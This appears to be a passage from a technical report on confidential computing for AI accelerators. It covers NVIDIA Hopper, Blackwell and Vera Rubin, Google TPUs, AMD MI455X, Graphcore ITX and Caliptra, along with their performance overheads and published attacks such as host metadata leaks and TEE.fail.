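The published sources on Blackwell contradict each other. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds HBM encryption. They gave no source and could not test the claim because no cloud company then offered the B100 in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but only in a general introduction that covers every part of the system at once.

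*CloakLM* disagrees and says that both Hopper and Blackwell keep weights in HBM as plaintext and only control who can read them. It argues that encryption would slow every memory access too much. Yin and Wang also describe the memory of the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, as isolated but not encrypted, but they rely on Gu and colleagues, who tested only an H100.

Yin and Wang's measurements do not establish whether the B300 encrypts its memory in confidential mode. In that mode, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 0.12% longer. These results are consistent with unencrypted memory, but also with an encryption circuit fast enough to keep up with the data. A test of memory access was 8.8% slower in confidential mode, which could be a sign of encryption. But the reported figures come from single runs, so a difference of that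 size is weak evidence.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes say that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell product, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but they don't say this about the B200. The RTX PRO 6000 uses memory chips outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could more easily attach an interposer. This suggests that NVIDIA encrypts memory traffic only when it leaves the package. The RTX PRO 6000 also shows that encrypting GPU memory is practical in at least some products, although HBM carries data much faster and would be harder to encrypt.

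Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting and decrypting "GPU memories", but this doesn't establish that Blackwell encrypts its HBM. The passage covers both Blackwell and Hopper, and Hopper's HBM is unencrypted.

The HBM in the B200 and B300 is therefore probably protected by access controls but not encrypted, though these documents do not confirm this. It is even less clear whether Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that programs and data are protected inside Rubin's trusted execution environment, which would be true with or without encrypted HBM. A model owner worried about physical attacks should assume that the weights are in plaintext on all of these GPUs except the RTX PRO 6000.

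### Erasing the weights

The weights stay in the GPU's memory until the driver frees it or the GPU resets. When the driver frees memory, it writes commands to fill the area with zeros. It splits large areas into chunks and signs the commands for each one. SEC2 checks each signature before it erases anything, so the host cannot change the commands to leave part of the memory unerased. After the last chunk, the hardware clears its caches, the small, fast memories that might still hold copies.

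When a session ends, a reset wipes the GPU's memory and session keys, as it does when the mode changes. The data stays protected even if the host shuts down the virtual machine without warning, because the firewall stays up until the reset. The GPU must be reset before a new session can start, so the next customer cannot take over the previous session.

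## Can the protection cover a whole training run, and what does it cost?

When a model fits on one GPU, its data crosses only one exposed link inside the server, the PCIe connection. A training run for a leading model uses thousands of GPUs, which constantly exchange data over several kinds of link. For example, NVIDIA is working on a Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough to fill about 380 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

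Training repeats the same step, often millions of times. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. Each GPU uses its examples to calculate gradients, which show how each weight should change. The GPUs then add their gradients together, in an operation called an all-reduce, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. When a model is too large for one GPU, developers split it across several, which also have to exchange intermediate results at every layer.

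Someone who could read all this traffic might reconstruct the weights without access to any GPU's memory. The owner of a training run therefore needs encryption on every link and a valid attestation from every chip. With data parallelism, a thief would need only one unprotected GPU, because every GPU holds the same copy of the model.

### From one GPU to a rack

Hopper's original confidential mode gives each confidential virtual machine one GPU. A server can run several of these virtual machines at once, but according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, their GPUs cannot exchange data directly. This setup can serve a small model but cannot train a large one.

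The first version for several GPUs was Protected PCIe, which NVIDIA made generally available with version 12.8 of CUDA, its GPU programming software. One confidential virtual machine gets all eight GPUs in a Hopper server and the four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic between the GPUs. Data on PCIe is still encrypted, but the GPUs send each other plaintext over NVLink. Other customers can't read this plaintext because one customer has all the GPUs and switches, but someone who managed to attach a probe to the links could.

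Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, so several customers can share the same switches. Support for using several of these GPUs in one confidential virtual machine came later than the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA still supported only one B200 per virtual machine, but by July 2026 it listed support for up to eight B200s or B300s.

Yin and Wang tested confidential virtual machines on a server with eight B300 GPUs. The operator can divide the server only into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and activating a group takes 10 to 20 seconds. Two virtual machines with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each could see only its own pair. Within a pair, data moved over NVLink at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as between the processor and a GPU. With NVLink off, the GPUs had to communicate through ordinary network software at about 10 megabytes per second.

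Yin and Wang lost access to the server before they could run real work on groups of four or eight. Others have since filled that gap for eight GPUs, including the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, whose results appear in Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

With Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA wants to protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors as one trusted execution environment (TEE). NVIDIA says the rack encrypts NVLink, PCIe and the direct connections between processors and GPUs. It also supports the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard that lets a device such as a network card join the protected area. NVIDIA's earlier 72-GPU racks use its Grace processor, and the company's comparison table lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace.

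CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start offering the racks in the second half of 2026. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance", but the figure on its product page, up to 98% of normal speed, comes from a test of B300s.

| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between its GPUs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
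| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | None | Outside measurements |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs | NVLink, unencrypted | Outside measurements |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | NVLink, encrypted | Outside measurements |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, 36 processors | NVLink, encrypted | NVIDIA's descriptions |

### Between racks

Even 72 GPUs are a small part of a large training cluster. InfiniBand or Ethernet networks connect the racks, and much less is known about protecting those networks. None of the benchmarks described below covers more than one server.

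A network card normally reads a GPU's memory directly, using a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this because the card is outside the protected area. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, data bound for a GPU in another server instead goes from the first GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and on to the second GPU. At both ends it goes through a staging buffer, which moved only about 10 gigabytes per second on the B200. NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin rack to give each GPU 200 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth, 20 times as much.

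Vera Rubin could avoid the detour if the network card joined the protected area through TDISP. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 card has the necessary parts, including secure boot, attestation and hardware that encrypts traffic between GPUs in different racks. The owner would have to attest the card as well as the GPUs, because the card receives data in plaintext before encrypting it.

NVIDIA has a design for this larger scale. The abstract of a June talk by two of its engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), mentions a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing. But there are no public figures for its speed, so nobody outside NVIDIA can yet say how much the protection would slow a run on thousands of GPUs.

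### The switches that customers cannot check

Encrypting NVLink does not settle who controls the switches. On a B300 server, the host's operator runs Fabric Manager, a program that sorts the GPUs into groups and writes the routing tables that direct their traffic. Yin and Wang found that a customer can attest the virtual machine and the GPUs and see whether the links seem healthy, but cannot check which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it, or what is in the routing tables.

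If a dishonest operator sent a model owner's traffic to the wrong place, encryption should limit the damage. The recipient would get only scrambled data, as long as the GPUs had agreed on their keys with the right partners. Yin and Wang do not explain how GPUs check each other's identity when they set up those keys. The operator could still interrupt the training run or study the timing and size of messages, but NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

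The gap may matter more to an inspector, because the routing tables help show which GPUs can work together. An inspector checking how many chips were in a group would have to rely partly on the operator's word.

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own attested virtual machine and signing the routing tables. That would help with one server, but a rack has many more components to bind together. A valid report does not show which machine a GPU is in, so even 72 valid reports do not show that the GPUs share a rack. Nertney and Gilson write that one challenge NVIDIA has run into is binding separate components together so that a host cannot relay or substitute reports.

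### What slows down

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training, and Yin and Wang's B300 tests showed that confidential mode barely affects its speed. The delays they measured come from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU.

When a program used the GPU in the usual way, with a single CUDA context (the program's working state on the GPU), transfers to the B300 fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. At that rate, copying 100 gigabytes to the GPU takes about 9 seconds instead of 2. Splitting the transfer between several processes raised the rate to 34 gigabytes per second, so part of the loss comes from how the software is written.

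In an earlier University of Virginia study, *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog measured about 3 gigabytes per second on an H100. Yin and Wang later measured 10 gigabytes per second on an H200, which is also a Hopper GPU, but they used a different processor and different software, so the improvement may have little to do with the GPU.

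Each copy also adds a fixed delay, however little data it carries. Yin and Wang put this delay at roughly 330 microseconds, so 10,000 small copies would add 3.3 seconds. If each copy carried 32 bytes, they would total only 320 kilobytes, which the same link could move in about 30 microseconds at its full rate.

The 330-microsecond figure is an inference from timings inside the virtual machine, and it doesn't apply to every copy. When the program reused memory it had already set up on the GPU, a copy took 31 microseconds in confidential mode and 25 in normal mode. At those speeds, 10,000 copies would take only 0.06 seconds longer in confidential mode.

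Confidential mode also slows commands to the GPU. A GPU program consists of many small routines called kernels, and the processor has to launch each one. Verma and Drean found that a launch on the B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 7.4 without it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* reports a similar slowdown on a single B200, from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, and about 31 microseconds per launch when eight GPUs formed one group.

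Programmers can avoid most of this by recording a sequence of launches, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replaying it with one command. The B200 study tested this with a program that imitated a language model and made about 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph, and 4% longer when the whole step was recorded in one.

### Running a finished model

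Most published measurements are of inference, where the results vary widely. The table shows how far throughput (the number of tokens produced per second) fell in each Blackwell test. "Adapted" software includes changes made for confidential mode.

| Source | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Adapted SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 4 or 8 B200s, long answers | Adapted SGLang | About 1.5–3% |
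| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 1 B200 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Standard vLLM | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Standard vLLM | 30–48% |

SGLang and vLLM are programs for serving language models. The models and workloads differ between rows, but the software seems to explain much of the spread in results. Both programs normally save time by preparing the next token while the GPU is still copying the last one back. In confidential mode, that copy blocks the CPU until it finishes, so the two no longer overlap. The adapted software moves the wait to a separate thread so the main program can continue.

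Yin and Wang found a simpler fix that recovers part of the loss. In one test, vLLM produced 4,522 tokens per second in normal mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. Changing one setting to turn off vLLM's overlapping schedule raised the confidential-mode speed to 4,104, which closed 57% of the gap.

They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4. The model's file is about 63 gigabytes, which would cross the link in under six seconds even at the rate encryption allows, so most of the original 287 seconds came from inefficient software. Another existing loader had already brought the time down to 36 seconds. The 8.4-second result excludes the time needed to prepare eight CUDA contexts beforehand. Without that preparation, loading took 20 seconds.

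Researchers disagree about which delay matters most. Yin and Wang attribute nearly all of the slowdown in their main test to 1,138 small copies that each used newly allocated memory, and they rule out kernel launches. The B200 study attributes its delay to launches, because the measured 2.28 milliseconds per step matches about 185 launches at 12 microseconds each. Both could be right about their own tests. The B200 test handled eight requests at a time, compared with 128 in Yin and Wang's, and a fixed delay matters less when each step does more work.

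These results deserve some caution. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, took their B300 figures from single runs, and Verma and Drean also generally ran each test once. The B200 study, dated June 2026, comes from the company Confidential.ai, though it ran its main eight-GPU test five times in each mode, in two sessions. These companies benefit if customers believe the performance loss is small, so the large losses they report with standard software are more credible than the small ones they report after tuning. NVIDIA has the same interest, and its headline figure of 98% is close to the best case in its own table. University researchers have mostly tested Hopper chips. Chrapek and colleagues, for example, found losses of 4 to 8% on the H100.

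### Training

The overhead in training is different because the GPUs spend more of their time communicating with each other. An all-reduce usually arranges the GPUs in a ring. Suppose four GPUs each have 8 gigabytes of gradients, divided into four chunks of 2 gigabytes. In each of the first three rounds, every GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Each GPU then has the finished total for one chunk, and three more rounds pass the totals around the ring. By the end, each GPU has sent six chunks, or 12 gigabytes.

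With N GPUs, this takes 2(N − 1) rounds, and each GPU sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradients. Eight GPUs would need 14 rounds, but each would send only 14 gigabytes. Going from four GPUs to eight more than doubles the number of messages each GPU sends but adds only 17% to the data. Any fixed overhead per message therefore matters more as the ring grows.

In the first study of this problem, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long as normal on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. Training software usually sends gradients in small batches as soon as they are ready, so that communication overlaps with calculation. With encryption, these many small messages were the main cause of the slowdown. Sending gradients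 in larger batches helped, but training GPT-2-XL still took 3.03 times as long as normal.

Those figures are a poor guide to current hardware. Their experiment encrypted traffic between GPUs, which Hopper's Protected PCIe does not do. Verma and Drean write that the only earlier paper on several Hopper GPUs used emulated drivers, apparently referring to this paper. Later evidence is consistent with the experiment's finding that sending many small messages causes a slowdown, but not with the size of the slowdown.

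Two sets of measurements from 2026 used real confidential-computing hardware with eight GPUs. Verma and Drean reported lost throughput, which the table converts into extra time per step so the results can be compared.

| Source | Training task | GPUs | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | B200 | 11% |
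| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | B200 | 13% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Same dense model, 8-bit | B200 | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 27% |
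| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 42% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Each step involves less arithmetic than in full fine-tuning but almost as many commands and messages, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. Training a large model from scratch is closer to the workloads in the 16-bit and mixture-of-experts rows, where the GPUs spend most of each step on arithmetic. The 8-bit result is harder to interpret because developers use 8-bit numbers to save time, but in this test they were slower than 16-bit numbers even in normal mode. The set-up was probably not well tuned.

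If training took 11 to 13% longer across a whole cluster, a 90-day run would take an extra 10 to 12 days. That would be expensive for a developer with thousands of GPUs, though the slowdown is much smaller than those Lee and colleagues reported. But this estimate extrapolates from eight GPUs in one server, and the slow route between servers could make the true figure much higher.

The B200 study attributes the extra training time entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. It found that encryption cut NVLink's bandwidth by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. It reports a 10% loss for all-reduce operations, but its figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16%.

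Encryption seems to be only part of the explanation. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and almost as much, 9 to 13 microseconds, between Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt NVLink. They think the cause is work that NVIDIA's firmware does for every exchange. If so, faster encryption would not remove the delay, but a change to the firmware might.

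Blackwell may also lose speed because its NVSwitches can't add gradients together in confidential mode. Adding them as they pass through the switches normally saves the GPUs time and reduces traffic, but Blackwell's switches are outside the protected area and receive only encrypted numbers. Verma and Drean write that Hopper's switches are inside the protected area, and count this among the reasons several Hopper GPUs lose less speed than several Blackwell GPUs. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the programming functions for adding gradients in the switches as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too, so this may not explain the difference.

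The same problem could affect Vera Rubin. NVIDIA says that the rack encrypts NVLink traffic and that its switches can cut all-reduce traffic by up to half by doing some of the addition themselves. To add encrypted gradients in the usual way, a switch would have to decrypt them first, so the owner would have to trust and attest the switch too. NVIDIA's description of the rack does not explain whether the switches decrypt and add gradients in confidential mode or whether customers have to give up the faster method.

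## Which AI chips have these features?

Google and AMD also build roots of trust into their newest AI chips, but outsiders know much less about these chips than about NVIDIA's. Researchers have taken their own measurements of NVIDIA's H100s and B300s, while most public information about Google's and AMD's chips comes from the companies.

| | NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Google TPUs | AMD MI455X |
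|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | In the GPU, and on some boards also in a separate chip | In the newest chips, with a Titan chip in the server | In the GPU |
| Secure boot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote attestation | Customers can check it themselves | Google checks it internally | Advertised, with few details |
| Isolation from the host | Confidential mode | Servers that administrators cannot log in to | Trusted execution environment |
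| Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell only | Undocumented | Optional |
| What outsiders can inspect | Attestation reports, some source code, the chips themselves | Fingerprints of server programs, a commissioned review | Open-source programming software |

The table leaves out Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Huawei's Ascend, which may also have some of these features. Amazon runs Trainium in servers built on Nitro, its own hardware for separating customers from the host, but server-level protection is not evidence of what the Trainium chip itself can attest.

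NVIDIA's confidential mode also covers the H20 and H800, two Hopper chips designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list a minimum firmware version for each chip in single-GPU confidential mode. For the mode that joins eight GPUs, the notes list only the main Hopper firmware, so it is less clear whether the H20 and H800 support it. NVIDIA evidently did not remove the security hardware from these chips, so in principle an H20 in a Chinese data centre could prove its identity to a foreign inspector the same way an H100 does to a customer.

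### Google's TPUs and Titan

Google designs its own accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and its own security chip, Titan, which Google Cloud introduced in 2017. Titan is a microcontroller on the server's circuit board. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), Titan sits between the flash memory that stores the boot firmware and the components that run it, so Titan can check the firmware before those components start.

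Titan can show that a machine started correctly without sending a signed report. During start-up, each layer of software measures the next, and the machine can unlock a secret credential only if all the measurements match Google's policy. A machine that can use its credential must therefore have started correctly. Google Cloud calls this implicit attestation. It works well for Google, which sets the policy, but an outsider learns much less because they would have to trust that Google set the right policy.

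Google extended this architecture to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation, according to the company's paper *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes a service that runs Gemini models on private data from people's phones. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) calls the older TPU v5p "Titan-backed" too, which probably refers to a Titan chip in the server.

The newer Ironwood TPU also has a root of trust inside the chip. A slide on confidential computing in *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) lists hardware support for secure boot, secure debugging and two PCIe standards that let a host check a device's identity and firmware. The slides contain no mention of encryption on the links that join up to 9,216 Ironwood chips. Google encrypts traffic between the servers in its private AI service, but that traffic runs on a different network.

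Google describes its hardened TPU platform as comparable to a typical trusted execution environment, but the protection seems to work differently. Ordinary servers in the same service use AMD's confidential virtual machines. For the TPU servers, Google emphasises that only approved programs can run and that nobody can open a command line, even in an emergency. These restrictions protect users from a rogue administrator as long as Google's software enforces them.

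Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the service, and the reviewers spent 100 person-days on it. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a phone encrypts its request with a public key it already knows. Google's key store decrypts the request only for a server with a valid token, which another Google system, Borg Prime, issues after checking the server's attestation. The phone never checks the TPU's evidence itself. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design strongly limits what a malicious insider can do, but that Google as an organisation could still expose the data.

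Google publishes fingerprints of the service's programs in a public ledger. In November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases. Until it does, the evidence is of little use to an inspector checking Google itself.

### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, has the documented security features closest to those of NVIDIA's designs. An AMD white paper lists a root of trust in the silicon, support for SPDM (the protocol that NVIDIA's driver and GPU also use to set up their keys), and a trusted execution environment with "Trusted I/O", which lets a device exchange data with a confidential virtual machine that does not have to trust the host. The virtual machine's protection extends across several GPUs.

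AMD's Helios rack connects 72 GPUs through 12 switches, using a form of Ethernet. A circuit in each GPU's network interface can encrypt the traffic with AES-256-GCM. If each GPU encrypts data for the receiving GPU, the switches can forward it without decrypting it, but the white paper does not explain where decryption takes place or who holds the keys.

A product brief from AMD (2026) also lists "memory encryption" but does not specify which memory. The phrase could refer to the GPU's HBM, or only to the memory of confidential virtual machines, which AMD's server processors already encrypt. The white paper describes the HBM in detail but does not mention encrypting it. As with NVIDIA's B200 and B300, a cautious model owner should assume that weights in the HBM are in plaintext.

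The brief also advertises attestation while the chip is running, but neither document specifies what the GPU measures or how much the protections slow it down. AMD's programming software, ROCm, is open source, but the firmware in the root of trust may not be.

Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reported that Helios shipments would begin in the same quarter as the launch, and AMD expected large deployments in the second half of 2026. The same series includes the MI430X, a chip for scientific computing and government-backed AI that AMD expects to release in 2027.

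### Graphcore's alternative

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes ITX, a set of hardware extensions for chips made by the British company Graphcore. Researchers from Microsoft and Graphcore designed ITX to protect an accelerator without relying on a confidential virtual machine on the server's processor.

With ITX, the owners of the model and the training data encrypt them before sending them to the server. The host passes the encrypted data to the accelerator but cannot read it. A hardware root of trust attests the accelerator and manages the protected session, and encryption engines on the chip decrypt the code and data at full PCIe speed. Several parties can so train a model together without trusting the host's processor, and a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX would not expose their data.

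The weights are also harder to reach physically. Graphcore's GC200 has about 900 megabytes of memory on the same piece of silicon as its computing circuits, and no HBM. ITX encrypts everything that leaves the chip, so someone who tapped its external connections would see only encrypted data. However, the on-chip memory is small, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would either fill the memory of more than 1,100 GC200s or require the chips to keep moving encrypted weights in and out.

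Graphcore included experimental support for ITX in a physical chip, the GC200. On a development board, ITX slowed standard training tasks by less than 5%. Training with ITX was up to 17 times as fast as on a general-purpose processor protected by SEV-SNP, but an accelerator should easily outperform such a processor at this work anyway. The low overhead is the more important result, although tests on a development board are weak evidence of how ITX would perform in a large cluster.

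### Caliptra

Most makers design their own roots of trust and keep the details private. Caliptra is a free, open-source root of trust, a design for a small block of circuitry and its firmware that a company can build into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, now hosts it.

Caliptra is one of the first parts of the chip to start. Its unchangeable code uses a secret in the chip's fuses to derive a unique identity, then checks and measures Caliptra's own firmware. When the rest of the chip loads code and settings, it sends fingerprints of them to Caliptra, which stores the fingerprints and signs them with an attestation key at a verifier's request. According to the version 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and creates its identity certificates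 in under 200 milliseconds.

Caliptra can also require two signatures on firmware, one from the chip's maker and one from its owner, so an owner could refuse an update that the maker had approved. Caliptra's measurements, like NVIDIA's, do not cover the AI model or the training data.

Version 1 of Caliptra was passive, meaning it measured and signed while another part of the chip handled secure boot and recovery. Later versions can do more.

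| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (2025) | An optional larger subsystem that handles secure boot, recovery and fuses; signatures designed to resist quantum computers |
| 2.1 (2025) | Key exchange designed to resist quantum computers; key management for self-encrypting drives |
| 2.2 (2026) | Loading firmware over USB; broader testing of the design |

CHIPS Alliance's draft specification for Caliptra 2.1 keeps the passive mode as an option. A chip that "contains Caliptra" might therefore use it for secure boot or only to sign measurements, and an inspector would need to know which.

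Quantum resistance matters because chips and recorded data can last for years. Someone could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if a powerful enough quantum computer became available. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, gives this risk as a reason for the new key exchange.

### Promises and products

CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning the companies have committed to using it in upcoming designs. The specification does not name the chips, but Microsoft's commitment could include Maia, its AI accelerator. AMD's may cover only its processors, because the same passage describes the company as a processor vendor. NVIDIA helped found the project but is not on the list of commitments.

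AI accelerators that definitely contain Caliptra are harder to find. Google Cloud wrote in September 2024 that Caliptra helps build trust in firmware on "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". But version 1.0 of the specification had come out only six months earlier, so Google may have been describing its plans rather than chips already in its data centres. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy call Ironwood's root of trust an "iROT", an abbreviation that Caliptra's documents also use, but they do not say it is Caliptra. AMD's MI455X documents list some of the standards that Caliptra supports but do not mention Caliptra.

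Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but does not name an AI chip either. Axiado says it uses Caliptra, but its chip helps control servers and is not an AI accelerator. In *Caliptra*, an early industry analysis, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require the design in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip that suppliers sold to their data centres. Such a requirement would put Caliptra into many accelerators, but an inspector can't yet assume that any particular accelerator has it.

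### What an open design lets a verifier check

Outsiders had to infer much of the H100's design, but anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, look for flaws or hidden functions, and run the published tests. Independent firms have audited the code and mathematically checked properties of the circuits.

An inspector could also rebuild the firmware from its source code, as CENSUS did with Intel's signing program, and compare the result's fingerprint with the one the chip reports. Publishing the code also lets attackers study it, but Caliptra's founders are betting that the extra scrutiny will improve security more than secrecy would.

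None of this proves that a given chip follows the published design. A maker could add a circuit that copies the secret key, and the chip would still produce valid signatures and correct fingerprints. Anderson and colleagues, discussing Google's TPUs, note that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a way to extract data. They add that computing on encrypted data could in theory remove the need to trust the maker, but it is many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

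Caliptra's specification also does not cover how a foundry integrates the block into a chip, how the physical layout resists attack, or how a factory protects the fused secrets while installing them. Caliptra's security depends on all three. For example, someone who copied a chip's secret in the factory could later impersonate that chip, however good the published code was.

The measurements can also be false. Caliptra signs the measurements that the rest of the chip sends, and in passive mode it relies on other firmware, which may be closed-source, to send the right ones. The draft for version 2.1 lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat and gives no countermeasure beside it.

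An inspector could cut open a few chips and compare their circuits with the blueprint under a microscope. This would destroy the samples and would not prove that the remaining chips were the same. Checking only Caliptra would be much easier than checking the whole accelerator, but it would leave the rest of the chip unverified. Bryankel counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the full Caliptra subsystem. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, not counting memory, equivalent to 0.002% of the 320 billion in an MI455X.

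According to CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra*, anyone can contribute to the open-source project, but major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of the founding companies. Open-source status alone would therefore not let a regulator decide how Caliptra works. A feature for outside inspectors would need the support of at least three of the four founding companies.

One proposal could make chips less dependent on their makers' certificates. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a talk by Google and AMD engineers on a specification that lets a data-centre operator or its customer issue their own certificate to a device. The Alliance expects Caliptra to adopt the specification. A regulator might use the same method to enrol chips under its own root certificate. It would still have to trust the maker when it first enrolled a chip, because the device would create a new key and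 link it to its existing attested identity.

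## How have these protections been broken?

Researchers have had the most success against NVIDIA's confidential mode by attacking the server's processor instead of the GPU. In October 2025, a team announced that it had stolen a signing key from a server's processor, then used the key to run unprotected GPU work that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. Tests on the H100 itself have found smaller leaks. Attacks that flip bits in GPU memory have worked on workstation cards, but not on the two HBM cards that researchers tried.

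These attacks require very different kinds of access. An administrator could carry out some of them from a keyboard, some require opening the server, and others require only renting a GPU in it.

### What a hostile host can still see

Before confidential mode existed, researchers showed that an attacker could reconstruct an AI model by recording the traffic on a server's memory and PCIe connections. Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between a confidential virtual machine and an H100 to test how well encryption now prevents this. Their attacker controls the host's software, as a cloud company's administrator might, and needs no special equipment.

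| Route | What the host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Message headers and queue positions, possibly the order of commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Rough size of large transfers, from their timing |
| Reports of memory errors | When a new error occurs |
| Management of memory shared by the processor and GPU | Queue positions and completion signals during set-up |
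| Erasing GPU memory | The erasing commands and their completion signals |
| Customers' programs | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software is closed source |

The contents of most messages were encrypted, but much of the information around them was not. For example, the driver and the GSP exchange commands through queues in ordinary memory, and an unencrypted list of 129 memory addresses shows where everything in the queues is. The host can use this list to find each message and see when the driver sends commands. Gu and colleagues warn that the host could also edit the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

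Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP over the life of a virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so a host could tell large transfers from small ones by timing them, without decrypting them.

The host can change completion signals as well as read them, including the unprotected signal the GPU sends when it finishes erasing memory. A host that forged this signal might make the driver treat the weights as erased when they were still in memory. This would probably not expose the weights, because the firewall would still block the host from that memory and the GPU would wipe it at the next reset.

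During set-up, the host might also be able to point the security processor SEC2 to false commands. SEC2 checks the signatures on its commands, so Gu and colleagues think it may reject the false ones.

None of these leaks exposes the model weights to the host. But the weights, prompts and program code travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, the one route that Gu and colleagues could not assess. They also tested only one GPU at a time, with driver versions 550 and 570, so the results may not apply to newer software or to groups of GPUs.

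Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the message headers and hiding the differences in timing. They attribute the leaks to older software that NVIDIA designed before it had to defend against the host and now has to update piece by piece.

### Stealing the processor's signing key

The confidential virtual machine holds the keys for all traffic with the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it can read everything the GPU receives. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX, all published between 2022 and 2026. They write that AMD and Intel need to respond to such flaws by promptly updating firmware and microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. But updates cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, an attack made public on 28 October 2025.

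In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed an interposer between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for similar work. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

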